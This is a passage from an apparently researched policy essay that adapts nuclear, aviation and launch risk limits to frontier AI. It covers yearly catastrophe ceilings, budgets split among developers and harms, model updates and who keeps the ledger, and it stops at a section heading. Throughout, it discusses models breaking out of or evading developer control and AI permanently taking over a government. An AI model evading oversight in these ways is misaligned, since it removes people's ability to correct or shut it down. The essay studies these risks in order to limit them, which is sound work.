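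Expected casualties have the advantage that an analyst can add up different hazards in one unit. The drawback is that a one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty uses up as much of the budget as a one-in-100-million chance of 10,000. The launch rule therefore has a separate provision for high-consequence events, which an operator can satisfy in three ways:

- It can use a system that aborts the flight.
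- It can show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened.
- It can show that the vehicle is reliable enough.

The second option applies no matter how unlikely the failure is. A comparable AI rule would limit the damage a model could do after a breakout, even if its developer thought a breakout almost impossible.

With AI, the worst case would dominate the calculation of expected deaths. A model with a budget of 0.0001 expected deaths per year would need a yearly probability of causing human extinction below one in 80 trillion, even if it posed no other risk. Nobody could demonstrate that, so a guess about extinction, the least understood event, would determine whether the model passed.

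### Why extinction needs its own limit

The Dutch rule has the same problem. Extended to the whole human population, it would allow one extinction in 6 × 10²² years, trillions of times the age of the universe. A regulator could choose a less steep curve but would still be extrapolating from accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people.

It makes more sense to limit extinction separately, because nobody would be left to correct a limit that proved too loose. By contrast, the Air Force could revise its launch limit after thousands of flights, and Japan's regulators added a limit on caesium releases after Fukushima.

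Permanent loss of control raises the same problem, and a death toll might not capture it at all. If AI systems took over a country's government and its people could never remove them, but nobody died, the event would not count towards a limit on deaths. A goal that covers loss of control has to describe the outcome in words, such as "people lose the ability to correct or shut down AI systems, with no realistic prospect of regaining it", and limit its probability.

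### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Current laws define catastrophe mostly by the size of the harm, and their thresholds are far below extinction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

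- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under this definition, 10,000 deaths in 10,000 separate incidents would not be a catastrophe. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set a slightly higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold, as a significant impact on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A 2022 US law on global catastrophic risk, which is not specific to AI, covers events that would set back civilisation worldwide and defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

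None of these definitions includes a yearly probability. A "foreseeable and material" risk could be one in 20 or one in 20,000, so the law settles which events a safety goal might cover but not how rare they should be.

### The figures that researchers have proposed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the strictest proposal. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if people accept a one-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, they should accept at most a one-in-100-million to one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

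That comparison depends on an estimate of the present risk. The article quotes the heads of AI companies, who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent but give no period. If 10 per cent is spread evenly over a century, the yearly risk is about one in 1,000, which matches the gap Russell describes. If it is spread over a decade, the gap is ten times larger.

Russell's starting figure for a meltdown is also a thousand times stricter than Japan's core-damage target of one in 10,000 per year. If extinction should be 10 to 100 times rarer than core damage, Japan's target implies a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. But a core-damage accident may kill nobody outside the plant, so making the death of everyone only 100 times rarer seems far too lax. Russell's limit may well be reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about extinction and cannot be derived from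 reactor rules.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that regulators set a separate limit for each kind of harm and require developers to show they meet it. Their examples allow a probability of one in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They present the figures as illustrations and do not state a period. This matters because one in 100,000 per model is a much looser limit than one in 100,000 per year for the whole industry. It is also hard to see why the limit for concentration of power should be 100 times looser than the limit for loss of control, if either could be permanent.

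At the permissive end of the range, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example shows how a developer could combine a described scenario with a numerical probability when the severity is hard to measure. Another example, which the paper calls fictional, uses 1 per cent per year for economic damage on the scale of $500 million. The paper calls for a documented justification, such as a cost-benefit analysis, for any large departure from the norms of other industries.

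Koessler and colleagues do not propose a numerical risk limit for AI. They describe three ways to set one: look at the risks people already accept, copy another industry's limit, or weigh costs against benefits. They think weighing costs against benefits may be necessary because no other industry has comparable benefits. They also warn that the period the limit covers matters. A yearly limit would fit the business cycle, but a terrorist might need several years to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

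*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from another group at Berkeley, also focuses on how to choose limits. It recommends comparing a model with a suitable base case, leaving a safety margin for estimation errors, and involving many affected groups in the decision.

The yearly figures range from one in a billion to one in ten, mainly because they concern such different events. There is no consensus on any of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists the criteria for acceptable risk among the field's unsolved problems.

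### Total risk or added risk

Criminals already attack power grids without help from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probability of a deadly attack is 2 per cent and that a new model raises it to 2.1 per cent. If a regulator limited the total to 1 per cent, no developer could comply, and banning the model would still leave the probability at 2 per cent. This is the best argument for limiting only the risk that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues generally favour such a limit for dangers that exist without AI. They want the added risk expressed in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

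The case for limiting total risk is that small additions accumulate. If ten successive models each add 0.1 percentage points, the probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent, even though each developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference. Companies could also manipulate the baseline by comparing their models with what competitors already offer or expect to offer soon. Koessler and colleagues fear that each company would then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

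Japanese engineers faced a similar choice over changes to existing reactors. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency describes a draft standard from the Atomic Energy Society of Japan that limits both the increase in CDF and the total. An operator may not make a change that raises CDF by more than one in 100,000 per year, which is a tenth of the performance goal. An increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year requires compensating measures. If the reactor's CDF was already one in 100,000 per year or higher, the operator also has to confirm that the new total meets the goal.

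The same arrangement could work for AI if regulators fixed the baseline as a world without frontier AI. The ceiling would then cover all the risk that frontier AI has added, and the risk added by each new model would count toward it. Attacks that would have happened without frontier AI would not count. For a loss of control over AI, the baseline is zero, so total and added risk are the same.

### Whether benefits should raise the limit

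People accept far more than a one-in-a-million risk from driving because cars are useful. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count in defining a limit, even if they do not count in applying it. For AI, the strongest version of this argument is about saving lives. Suppose AI-assisted medicine would save 100,000 people a year. A limit that delayed it by a year to prevent 8,000 expected deaths would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

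The main objection is that the people who benefit may not be the people who die, and most of those at risk never agreed to the exchange. The benefits of a particular model can also be much smaller than those of AI as a whole. If a safer competitor would make the same medical discoveries six months later, the riskier model only provides their benefits six months sooner.

Shipping regulators have tried to quantify this trade-off. They used aviation to work out how much benefit society should receive for each expected death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that this measure would work poorly for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of scientific advances.

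The benefits of AI are a better reason to accept a risk of recoverable disaster than a risk of extinction. Delaying AI means losing the lives it would have saved in the meantime, but extinction would end the benefits too.

### Whether future generations count

On a simple count of deaths, extinction is eight times as bad as an event that kills a billion people. Those who count future generations think this badly understates the difference, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could have descendants for thousands of years. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, more people would be born in the next century than are alive today. Safety rules already protect some of these future people. ONR's draft requires adequate protection from radiation for people "present and future", but it concerns people who will exist anyway and does not address whether it would be bad if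 they were never born.

Critics reply that someone who never exists is not a victim. They can add that any calculation that includes trillions of possible people depends almost entirely on a guess about how long humanity would otherwise survive, and that future people would also lose out if excessive caution held back useful technology. The dispute affects how strict a limit on extinction risk should be, but a limit is needed either way, because extinction would kill 8 billion living people and leave no second chance.

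### Who has the standing to choose

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a similar argument for requiring developers to obtain a regulator's approval before they train or deploy the most capable models: the risks are widely distributed, while the rewards go to a few firms.

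Competition is another reason to take the choice away from companies. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm, but that competitors would overtake any company that did so alone and its investors would remove its chief executive. A company that set itself a strict limit would face the same pressure to loosen it. He has urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV.

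The best argument for letting developers set the first limit is that they already decide what risk is acceptable each time they release a model, even if nobody writes down a number. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limit through a democratic process, but until they do, developers should publish their own limits after consulting the public. Developers also know more about their models than regulators do, although Koessler and colleagues note that governments may know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

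A national regulator has a weaker claim to set the risk limit for AI than for a reactor. The US government represents about 4 per cent of the people whom an American model could harm, and no international body has the authority to set a limit on behalf of the rest. A national limit is still more legitimate than one set by a company, and governments could later agree on a shared ceiling.

### An invented ceiling

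Suppose governments agreed on a top-level goal that limited the yearly probability of catastrophe from all frontier AI together to 1 in 10,000, a figure invented for this example. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without frontier AI. At that limit, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 1 per cent. By coincidence, British authorities used the same yearly figure as the point at which the risk of 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances became unacceptable.

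Whether this ceiling would also keep individual risk below one in a million depends on how bad the catastrophes are. It would do so if the average catastrophe killed no more than 80 million people, or 1 per cent of the world's population:

0.0001 catastrophes per year × 0.01 probability of death = 0.000001 individual risk per year

If every catastrophe caused extinction, individual risk would be 100 times higher. Even the looser of Russell's limits on extinction would be met only if no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 killed everyone. A real goal would need a separate figure for extinction.

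The 20 imaginary models' combined risk from breakouts, about one in 5,000 per year, is already about twice the ceiling. Their developers would have to halve that risk or run only ten of the models, and even then no other frontier AI could add any risk.

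## Dividing the goal among developers, deployments and kinds of harm

The hypothetical ceiling for all frontier AI combined is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, but no developer could tell from that figure how much risk it may take. A regulator would first have to decide what to count, and then divide the ceiling into risk budgets.

### A unit for each stage

Frontier AI has no unit of operation that repeats as closely as a reactor-year. A reactor-year works as a unit because the core, the containment and the surrounding population change little from one year to the next. A target can therefore stand for decades, and engineers can pool the records of many similar plants.

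A training run happens once, so its budget can be one probability for the whole run. The budget should cover the time from the first day of training until the developer deletes the model or moves it to the next stage. If thieves copied the weights during that time and used them in an attack a year later, the attack would count against the run. But a budget per run does not limit the number of runs. US launch rules have the same gap, since ten times as many launches may cause ten times as many casualties. Each developer therefore also needs a yearly budget for all its training.

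A yearly budget fits internal use and hosted models better, because the developer can renew or end them. The natural unit is the model-year, so a model withdrawn after three months would use a quarter of its yearly share. After withdrawal, the model should still count against the budget at a lower rate, because a terrorist may act on advice it has already given.

Openly released weights need a budget with no end date. Suppose, as a separate invented case, that an open model adds a risk of 1 in a million in its first year. The total over all future years is 2 in a million if better defences halve the risk every year, but it reaches 20 in a million after 20 years if the risk stays constant. The yearly risk might also grow, since users can retrain the model or connect it to better tools.

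Because the ceiling is yearly, the simplest approach is to count the model's risk against the developer's budget in every year that people can still use it. A developer that published one such model a year, each with a constant risk, would have 10 in a million of its yearly budget committed after ten years, with no way to recover it. Regulators would have to approve a model's use of the budget for all those years before its release.

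A model-year does not measure how heavily people use a model. If a model with a budget of 5 in a million per year carries out 10 billion tasks in a year, the average risk per task must be no more than 5 in 10¹⁶. That limit falls to a tenth if use grows tenfold. A developer might prefer a budget per task, which would let its total permitted risk grow with its sales, but total risk would then have no ceiling. Developers could also manipulate the number of models counted by presenting a family of models as one, or one model as several. A fixed total for each developer removes most of the incentive to do this.

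### An invented allocation

Every figure in this example is invented. The regulator holds back 20 per cent of the ceiling and divides the rest equally among four developers. Each developer keeps a quarter of its share for training and internal use. It divides the remainder among three deployed models, then splits each model's share among three kinds of harm.

| Budget | Millionths per year | Calculation |
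|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reserve | 20 | 20 per cent of 100 |
| Each of four developers | 20 | (100 − 20) ÷ 4 |
| A developer's training and internal use | 5 | a quarter of 20 |
| Each of its three deployed models | 5 | (20 − 5) ÷ 3 |
| One model: biological misuse | 2.5 | 50 per cent of 5 |
| One model: cyber misuse | 1.5 | 30 per cent of 5 |
| One model: loss of control | 1.0 | 20 per cent of 5 |

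The shares add up to the ceiling: four developers at 20 and a reserve of 20 make 100.

The reserve covers harms that nobody has listed, models already in circulation and new developers. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency describes a similar reserve in British regulators' limits for workers at nuclear sites. The regulators wanted a worker's total risk of death to stay below 1 in 1,000 per year. Radiation in normal operation could account for up to 8 in 10,000, which left 2 in 10,000 for accidents. They set the accident limit at 1 in 10,000, partly because the risk to workers is hard to estimate, which left a tenth of the total unallocated.

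A developer could divide its 5 in a million for training and internal use into 0.5 for each of four large training runs and 3 for a year of use by its own staff. This allowance of 5 in a million may be too small. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) stress in *Catastrophic Liability* that the risks emerge during development as well as after adoption, because a model might escape control or be stolen. A developer that used its strongest model only internally might reasonably move most of its 20 in a million to training and internal use and release fewer models.

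The split among kinds of harm is also a choice. Campos and colleagues describe a limit on risk as a budget that developers can "spend" on different capabilities, guided by experts, the expected benefits and the company's priorities. A company that wanted to build a better coding model might give cyber misuse a larger share. This puts the risk where the company expects the most benefit, but it also lets the company decide, for business reasons, how much cyber risk the public bears. A regulator could set a maximum for each kind of harm and let developers choose below it. In the invented split, loss of control gets the smallest share because it might be impossible to reverse.

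The imaginary model that breaks out once in 100 model-years would exceed these budgets. Its risk of catastrophe from breakouts alone was 10 in a million per model-year, which is ten times its share for loss of control and twice its whole budget. A separate limit on extinction would be far tighter. If governments adopted the looser of Russell's limits, 1 in 100 million per year, and divided it in the same way, each deployed model would get 5 in 10 billion per year.

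Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the risk budget of one AI system among its datasets, hardware and models instead of among kinds of harm. They do not assume that the three are independent, and they assign any risk that arises from a combination to one part or another. This could help a developer find what to fix, but a division by harm is easier to compare with a limit on deaths.

### When developers and copies multiply

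A fifth developer could take the whole reserve, leaving nothing for a sixth. If the regulator instead kept the reserve and divided the remaining 80 in a million again, five developers would get 16 each and ten would get 8. According to Koessler and colleagues, 16 companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to set thresholds for severe risks. If 16 companies shared the 80 equally, each would get 5 in a million for everything it does, as much as the example gives a single deployed model.

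Existing developers would then have to withdraw models because a competitor had entered the market. If the regulator protected their shares, newcomers would have to wait for one of them to leave. Shares that expire after a year or two would ease the problem, because a developer could not treat its share as permanent property.

A hosted model may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, which count as one model-year as long as the risk estimate covers them all. With an open model, many companies can each run their own copy. If 100 companies each offer a service that adds a risk of 0.1 in a million per year, no single service looks dangerous, but together they add 10 in a million, twice the budget of a deployed model. The total should count against the original developer, because its decision to publish the model made all of the services possible.

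The same reasoning applies to stolen weights. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they fail to secure their plants, and argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse by others. If the risk of theft did not count against a developer's risk budget, the developer could save money on security without using up any of that budget.

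### Risks that are not independent

The sum of the shares is an upper limit on the yearly probability of at least one catastrophe, provided that each estimate is right and complete. If the 12 deployed models each use their full 5 in a million and fail independently, that probability is almost 60 in a million. If they share a flaw and always fail together, it is 5 in a million, but every disaster then involves all 12 models. Under the invented ceiling, an event with 1,000 deaths and one with 10 million each count as one catastrophe, so models with a common flaw look safer than models that fail independently. The same problem arises when six reactors share a site.

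Adding up developers' risk estimates can also miss disasters that need more than one model. An attacker might use one company's model to design a pathogen and another's to get past a DNA supplier's checks. If each developer estimated its risk without considering the other's model, both would miss the attack. Each developer should therefore account for its competitors' models in its own estimate. This might count the attack twice, but double counting errs on the side of caution.

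Correlated mistakes are the biggest threat to the budget. Suppose all four developers rely on the same test, and it underestimates their risk by a factor of ten. Each appears to be within its allocation of 20 in a million per year, but the true total is 800 in a million, or 1 in 1,250. The reserve would only have covered a true total 25 per cent above the estimate.

Aircraft engineers have to look for such hidden connections before they treat failures as independent. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recommends checking for equipment so close together that one failure could damage its neighbours, for outside events such as a fire or a bird strike that could disable several systems, and for common errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. AI developers could look for models in the same data centre, attacks that work on many models, and shared training data or safety filters.

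The FAA guidance also limits the risk from failures that might go unnoticed. Where a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, engineers assume the hidden one has already happened. They then add up the probabilities of the other failures that could then cause the catastrophe, and the total should be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. An AI regulator could similarly ask each developer to assume that an attack on a widely used filter is already circulating, and to limit the remaining risk. Nobody would need to estimate how likely such an attack was.

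### A plant with many unrelated accidents

Biological misuse and loss of control have little in common, and no single event comes before both of them in the way that core damage comes before a large release. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve used nuclear fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, have a similar difficulty. Solvent can catch fire, hydrogen can explode, liquid waste can boil if its cooling fails, and a chain reaction can start by accident. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's 2010 review therefore proposed a procedure that sets a separate target for each type of accident:

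1. Group accidents that resemble one another.
2. Find the bounding consequence of each group, meaning its largest reasonable harm. This leaves out sequences that are too rare to matter and the extreme end of what is physically possible.
3. Count the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk in each group.
4. Set a target frequency for each group so that the whole plant meets the safety goal.

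The agency tried this on a solvent fire at a model plant resembling the one at Rokkasho in northern Japan. It assumed that 300 litres of solvent leaked into a sealed room where the plant purifies plutonium, and burned completely in 45 minutes. The analysts mainly wanted to know whether smoke would clog the filters until they burst. They estimated that 31 kilograms of soot and condensed solvent would reach the filters, which could take 131 kilograms. With the filters intact, someone at the site boundary would receive less than 0.1 millisieverts. The agency still adopted a bounding dose of 2 millisieverts, because an earlier assessment of the site had used that figure.

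The target follows from the limit on individual risk. If solvent fires may account for a per cent of the plant's total risk:

target = (safety goal × a/100) ÷ (bounding dose × probability of death per sievert × 0.1)

= (0.000001 × a/100) ÷ (0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1)

= a × 0.001 fires per year

The 0.05 is the probability of a fatal cancer per sievert. The 0.1 converts a dose calculated under the official weather guidelines into the dose to an average person near the site. If solvent fires are allowed to account for 10 per cent of the risk, the target is one fire in 100 years.

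For boiling waste, the agency used a bounding dose of 50 millisieverts, so the same formula gives a stricter target. The inputs give 4b × 10⁻⁵ per year, where b is the percentage share, but the review prints 4b × 10⁻⁴. At a share of 10 per cent, the correct target is once in 2,500 years, and the printed one would allow the accident ten times as often.

Both targets are far looser than the plant needs. The agency was confident that solvent fires would happen less than once in a million years, compared with a target of one in 100 years. At plants that make uranium fuel, even the worst accidents expose the neighbours to very little radiation. The agency noted that such a plant could have its worst accident every year and still meet the goal, and suggested that limits on the risk to workers might be more useful there. A developer that derived targets only from deaths could similarly conclude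 that frequent small breakouts are acceptable, even though each one would be evidence that its controls do not work.

The procedure transfers to AI only in part. Grouping is easy enough, and the three kinds of harm in the invented allocation are a start, but a bounding consequence is much harder to find. A fire cannot burn more solvent than has leaked, but an engineered disease has no comparable physical limit. The invented ceiling avoids some of this difficulty because it limits the probability of a catastrophe, whatever its size. A developer needs only the probability that a given event leads to at least 1,000 deaths, for which the most cautious value is 1.

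The percentage a is harder to set. The agency observed that an operator needs a rough picture of the whole plant's risk to choose it sensibly. Nobody has such a picture for a frontier model, so the first shares would rest on judgement, and regulators would have to revise them as estimates improved.

The review also tested whether one target could serve several plants. For a solvent fire at the older plant in Tokai, it calculated a dose of about 0.013 millisieverts, even if the fire lasted two hours. The agency concluded that common targets would be very difficult to set because plant designs differ so much. Two AI models with the same overall budget may likewise need different targets for the same kind of event.

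### The objection to equal shares

The British limits set how often accidents in each range of doses may happen, with lower frequencies for larger doses. Regulators can set such limits without first studying each plant, but the Japan Atomic Energy Agency preferred targets for individual accident types, mainly because they are easier to use once set. Under the British limits, the operator still has to work out how often each accident may happen, and the regulator has to check the result.

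The agency's main objection was that the staircase gives each range of doses an equal share of the risk, but a real plant's risk is rarely spread evenly. If most of a plant's accidents fall in one range, it can exceed the limit for that range even though its total risk meets the safety goal.

The invented allocation would have the same problem if its shares were equal. Dividing a model's budget of 5 in a million equally among three harms gives each about 1.7. Suppose a model has an estimated risk of 2.4 from biological misuse, 0.5 from cyber misuse and 0.5 from loss of control. Its total of 3.4 is well within the budget, but it fails because its risk from biological misuse exceeds 1.7. With the unequal shares of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, it passes.

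However, developers could abuse unequal shares. If a developer may fit the shares to its model, a model that is unusually good at biology gets a larger allowance for biological misuse because it is dangerous. The agency accepted that a regulator would have to review the shares for each plant.

Banerjee and Raju would allow more flexibility by comparing the total risk with the total budget, so savings in one part can offset an excess in another. This makes sense if all the estimates are equally reliable, but otherwise a developer could use an optimistic guess about loss of control to offset a well-documented excess in cyber risk. A regulator could count only savings that the developer had calculated from a cautious upper estimate of the risk.

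Limits on individual accidents can also fail to limit the total risk, as happened in Britain. The regulators first intended their staircase of frequency limits for risks to workers to cover all accidents at a facility together. They found that too strict and applied it to single accidents instead, which left the number of accidents in each range unlimited. In its own designs, British Nuclear Fuels, which made and reprocessed fuel, allowed each accident sequence no more than 10 per cent of the frequency limit for its range, although 11 sequences at that maximum would still exceed the limit together.

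### How aviation reaches one in a billion

The best-known allocation by equal shares is the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. According to the FAA, the figure dates back to the British certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authorities estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Such faults should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours.

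At first, the limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions together. The authorities found it impractical to analyse every hazard and prove that the sum was low enough. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions, and gave each an equal share:

0.000001 severe accidents per flight hour × 0.1 from aircraft systems ÷ 100 conditions = 0.000000001 per flight hour for each condition

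*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, describes the number 100 as an arbitrary assumption. Campos and colleagues calculate that a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. If an aircraft had 100 conditions at that limit, one of them would occur about every 1,140 years of continuous flight.

The NRC applied similar arithmetic to the whole fuel-plant industry. Its guidance aimed for no more than one very serious accident in 100 years across all such plants in the country. It assumed 1,000 accident scenarios and so allowed each a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. The 1,000 was a placeholder until the plants had finished their own analyses and the scenarios could be counted. This is a closer precedent for AI than the aviation rule, because the total allowed frequency stays the same if the industry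 grows.

Dividing the goal equally among an assumed number of failures spares engineers from adding up every risk, but the total stays within the goal only if the assumed number is right. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA can cite decades of acceptably safe service by aircraft systems, but AI has no such record and no agreed list of routes to catastrophe. If a regulator assumed 100 routes for a deployed model, each would be allowed a risk of 5 in 100 million per year, and a developer could double its allowance for one route by describing it as two.

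The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA warns in its guidance that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. An AI regulator could adopt the ban on single failures before it had any trustworthy probabilities. A developer would then have to show that a catastrophe required at least two independent safeguards to fail.

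### Model updates as changes to a plant

A budget fixed at release soon goes out of date, because a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools, let it compute for longer or relax a filter, and each change can alter the risk. Aircraft regulators face the same problem when aircraft are modified. At a minimum, the FAA expects the company to assess how a change affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a short statement that the assessment still holds or a new plan to show that the aircraft complies.

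The draft Japanese standard for changes to reactors caps any increase in risk at a tenth of the performance goal and requires compensating measures for increases above a hundredth. By the same rule, an update to a deployed model with a risk budget of 5 in a million could add no more than 0.5 in a million, and would need compensating measures if it added more than 0.05 in a million.

Suppose the invented model starts with an estimated risk of 2 in a million and its developer updates it every month. Each update adds 0.4 in a million, which is below the limit of 0.5 for a single update. After seven updates the risk is 4.8 in a million, and the eighth raises it to 5.2, which exceeds the model's budget even though every update stayed within the limit.

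The draft standard's check on the total guards against this, because the starting point for each change includes all earlier increases, as the Japan Atomic Energy Agency explains. But the check applies only to increases of at least a hundredth of the goal. If the same AI developer made weekly updates that each added 0.04, none would trigger the check, and the model would exceed its budget after 76 weeks. A regulator should therefore require a fresh estimate of the total at fixed intervals, however small the updates.

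The draft standard also requires the operator to consider compensating measures if a change at least doubles the existing risk, even if the absolute increase is tiny. The drafters argued that risk estimates already vary several-fold, so a smaller rise would be hard to tell from noise. They disagreed over whether this relative test was worthwhile for very safe plants, but kept it to prevent any plant's safety from gradually eroding. Four successive increases of 50 per cent would still multiply the risk by about five without triggering the test. If the regulator instead compared every AI update with the version it first approved, the second increase would already bring the risk to more than twice the original.

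A single change can also affect several kinds of harm. The agency worked through an example with emergency diesel generators, which matter in eight of the nine types of accident it considered for the Rokkasho plant. To judge whether one generator could stay out of service for longer, it calculated what fraction of each accident's target the change would use up, then added the fractions. Nearly all of the increase came from accidents that a loss of power could cause. The effect was negligible for accidents where the generator only had to keep the fans running afterwards.

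An AI developer could treat removing a monitoring system the same way. Suppose it would add 0.25 in a million to the risk of biological misuse, 0.3 to cyber misuse and 0.1 to loss of control. Each increase is below 0.5, but the total is 0.65, so the developer could not make the change.

Banerjee and Raju propose to replace occasional checks with a continuous estimate. Their system would compare a deployed model's behaviour with what it predicted, infer which part of the model had become riskier, and adjust that part to stay within the budget. This could catch gradual drift that no single update explains. They acknowledge that someone still has to define harm and calibrate the ratings to it. That is difficult for catastrophes because the system would have few or no examples to learn from.

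### Who could keep the ledger

Someone has to record each developer's share, its estimates, its updates and the continuing deductions for its open models. Developers have the best information, but they also have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, which Koessler and colleagues list among the arguments against risk thresholds. A shared ceiling strengthens this incentive, because a developer that reports honestly loses business to its competitors.

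A regulator would be the obvious choice to keep the ledger, if it could inspect models and internal records. Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body and point to US nuclear law, which caps an operator's liability for an accident. They think a cap could also encourage AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, but acknowledge that it does nothing to limit the damage. They also cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, which found that formal compliance had allowed officials and operators to overlook uncomfortable facts. A ledger of precise-looking figures could lead regulators and AI developers to do the same.

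Insurers are another possibility, because they lose money if they accept an estimate that is too low. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers alone should be liable for certain AI disasters, up to a limit and even if nobody can prove negligence, and that they should be required to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter rules. The proposal also covers near misses, which would be needed to test a ledger's estimates.

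*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours requiring only the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes. If the law allowed each company to own its insurer, the largest would insure themselves. The paper instead suggests that governments encourage a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, like those nuclear operators have formed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a mutual, and describes a scheme in which the rest of the industry would pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not.

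In such a scheme, each developer would have a financial reason to check its competitors' estimates, and the expertise to do it. But if the regulator used them to decide which models could run, the members of a mutual would all benefit from low estimates. Insurance also accounts for harm only through payouts. An insurer that pays out at most $10 billion loses the same amount in a disaster that costs $20 billion as in one that costs $10 trillion, and after human extinction it would pay nothing. A regulator should therefore keep the ledger and use the insurers' estimates to check the developers'.

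Enforcement depends on the stage. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a hosted model that uses more than its share, but it cannot undo a theft during training or an open release, so it has to assess those risks beforehand. Fines after a catastrophe would come too late, and a bankrupt company could not pay them. When developers are in different countries, each regulator would also need to verify the others' entries. Otherwise, it would be limiting its own companies to make room for foreign ones.

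### Equal, auctioned or traded shares

Equal shares, as in the invented allocation, are simple and favour no developer. But they give a company with one minor model the same share as a company whose models serve a billion people. A developer could also split in two and claim a second share, so the regulator would have to treat companies under common control as one.

Dividing the risk budget in proportion to past use would disrupt the market least, but it would reward the developers that had taken the most risk before the rules began. Dividing it in proportion to expected benefit would produce more benefit for the same total risk, but the regulator would have to compare the benefits of, say, a medical research model and a programming assistant, and every developer would have an incentive to exaggerate its models' benefits.

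Governments could also auction shares, as some do with permits for carbon emissions, and spend the money on defences such as vaccines and stronger computer security. The people who bear the risk would at least receive something in return. But a bid reflects the profit a company expects, which can differ greatly from the benefit to society. The richest developer could also buy enough shares to shut out its competitors, unless governments capped each company's holding.

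Letting developers trade their shares after the first allocation is attractive for the same reason as trading pollution permits. A developer that could cut its risk cheaply would sell its spare share to one for whom cuts were expensive, keeping the total risk constant at a lower cost. The comparison fails on measurement, because an inspector can measure the carbon dioxide from a chimney but can only estimate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

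Suppose one of the invented developers withdraws a model and sells its share of 5 in a million to another. If the seller's estimate was accurate and the buyer's is ten times too low, the true risk falls by 5 in a million when the seller withdraws its model and rises by 50 in a million when the buyer uses the share. Trade would tend to produce such cases, because a developer that underestimates its risk believes it can run more models on each share and so can bid more than a competitor with an accurate estimate. Regulators should not allow developers to trade shares until they can compare estimates from different companies.

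Developers might also ask to save an unused share for a later year, for instance to cover an unusually risky training run. If all four saved their full 20 in a million and used it the following year, the risk that year could reach 160 in a million, even without drawing on the reserve. The two-year average would be within the ceiling, but the limit is yearly, and in the second year the public would face more than one and a half times the permitted risk.

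## Finding measurable events between a model's failure and a catastrophe

In the invented allocation, one deployed model is allowed to add a biological catastrophe risk of 2.5 in a million per year, or one catastrophe in 400,000 model-years. Nobody can check that figure by counting catastrophes, so an AI developer needs a measurable intermediate event, comparable to core damage in a reactor.

### Why core damage works

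Core damage meets four conditions:

- It is well defined. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, give it as an example of a "top event", the specified failure from which an analyst traces causes backwards through a fault tree.
- It comes before nearly all serious harm, because a light-water reactor can hardly release much radioactivity while its fuel is intact.
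- Analysts can model it from data on components. Pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough to count, even though cores almost never melt.
- Analysts can estimate the probability of harm after it, using the strength of the containment, the weather and the number of people nearby.

Meeting all four at once is hard. Events early in the chain are common enough to measure, but most don't lead to a catastrophe, so the analyst has to estimate the very small probability that one will. Events late in the chain have a clearer link to harm but are too rare to measure.

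### Four candidates for AI

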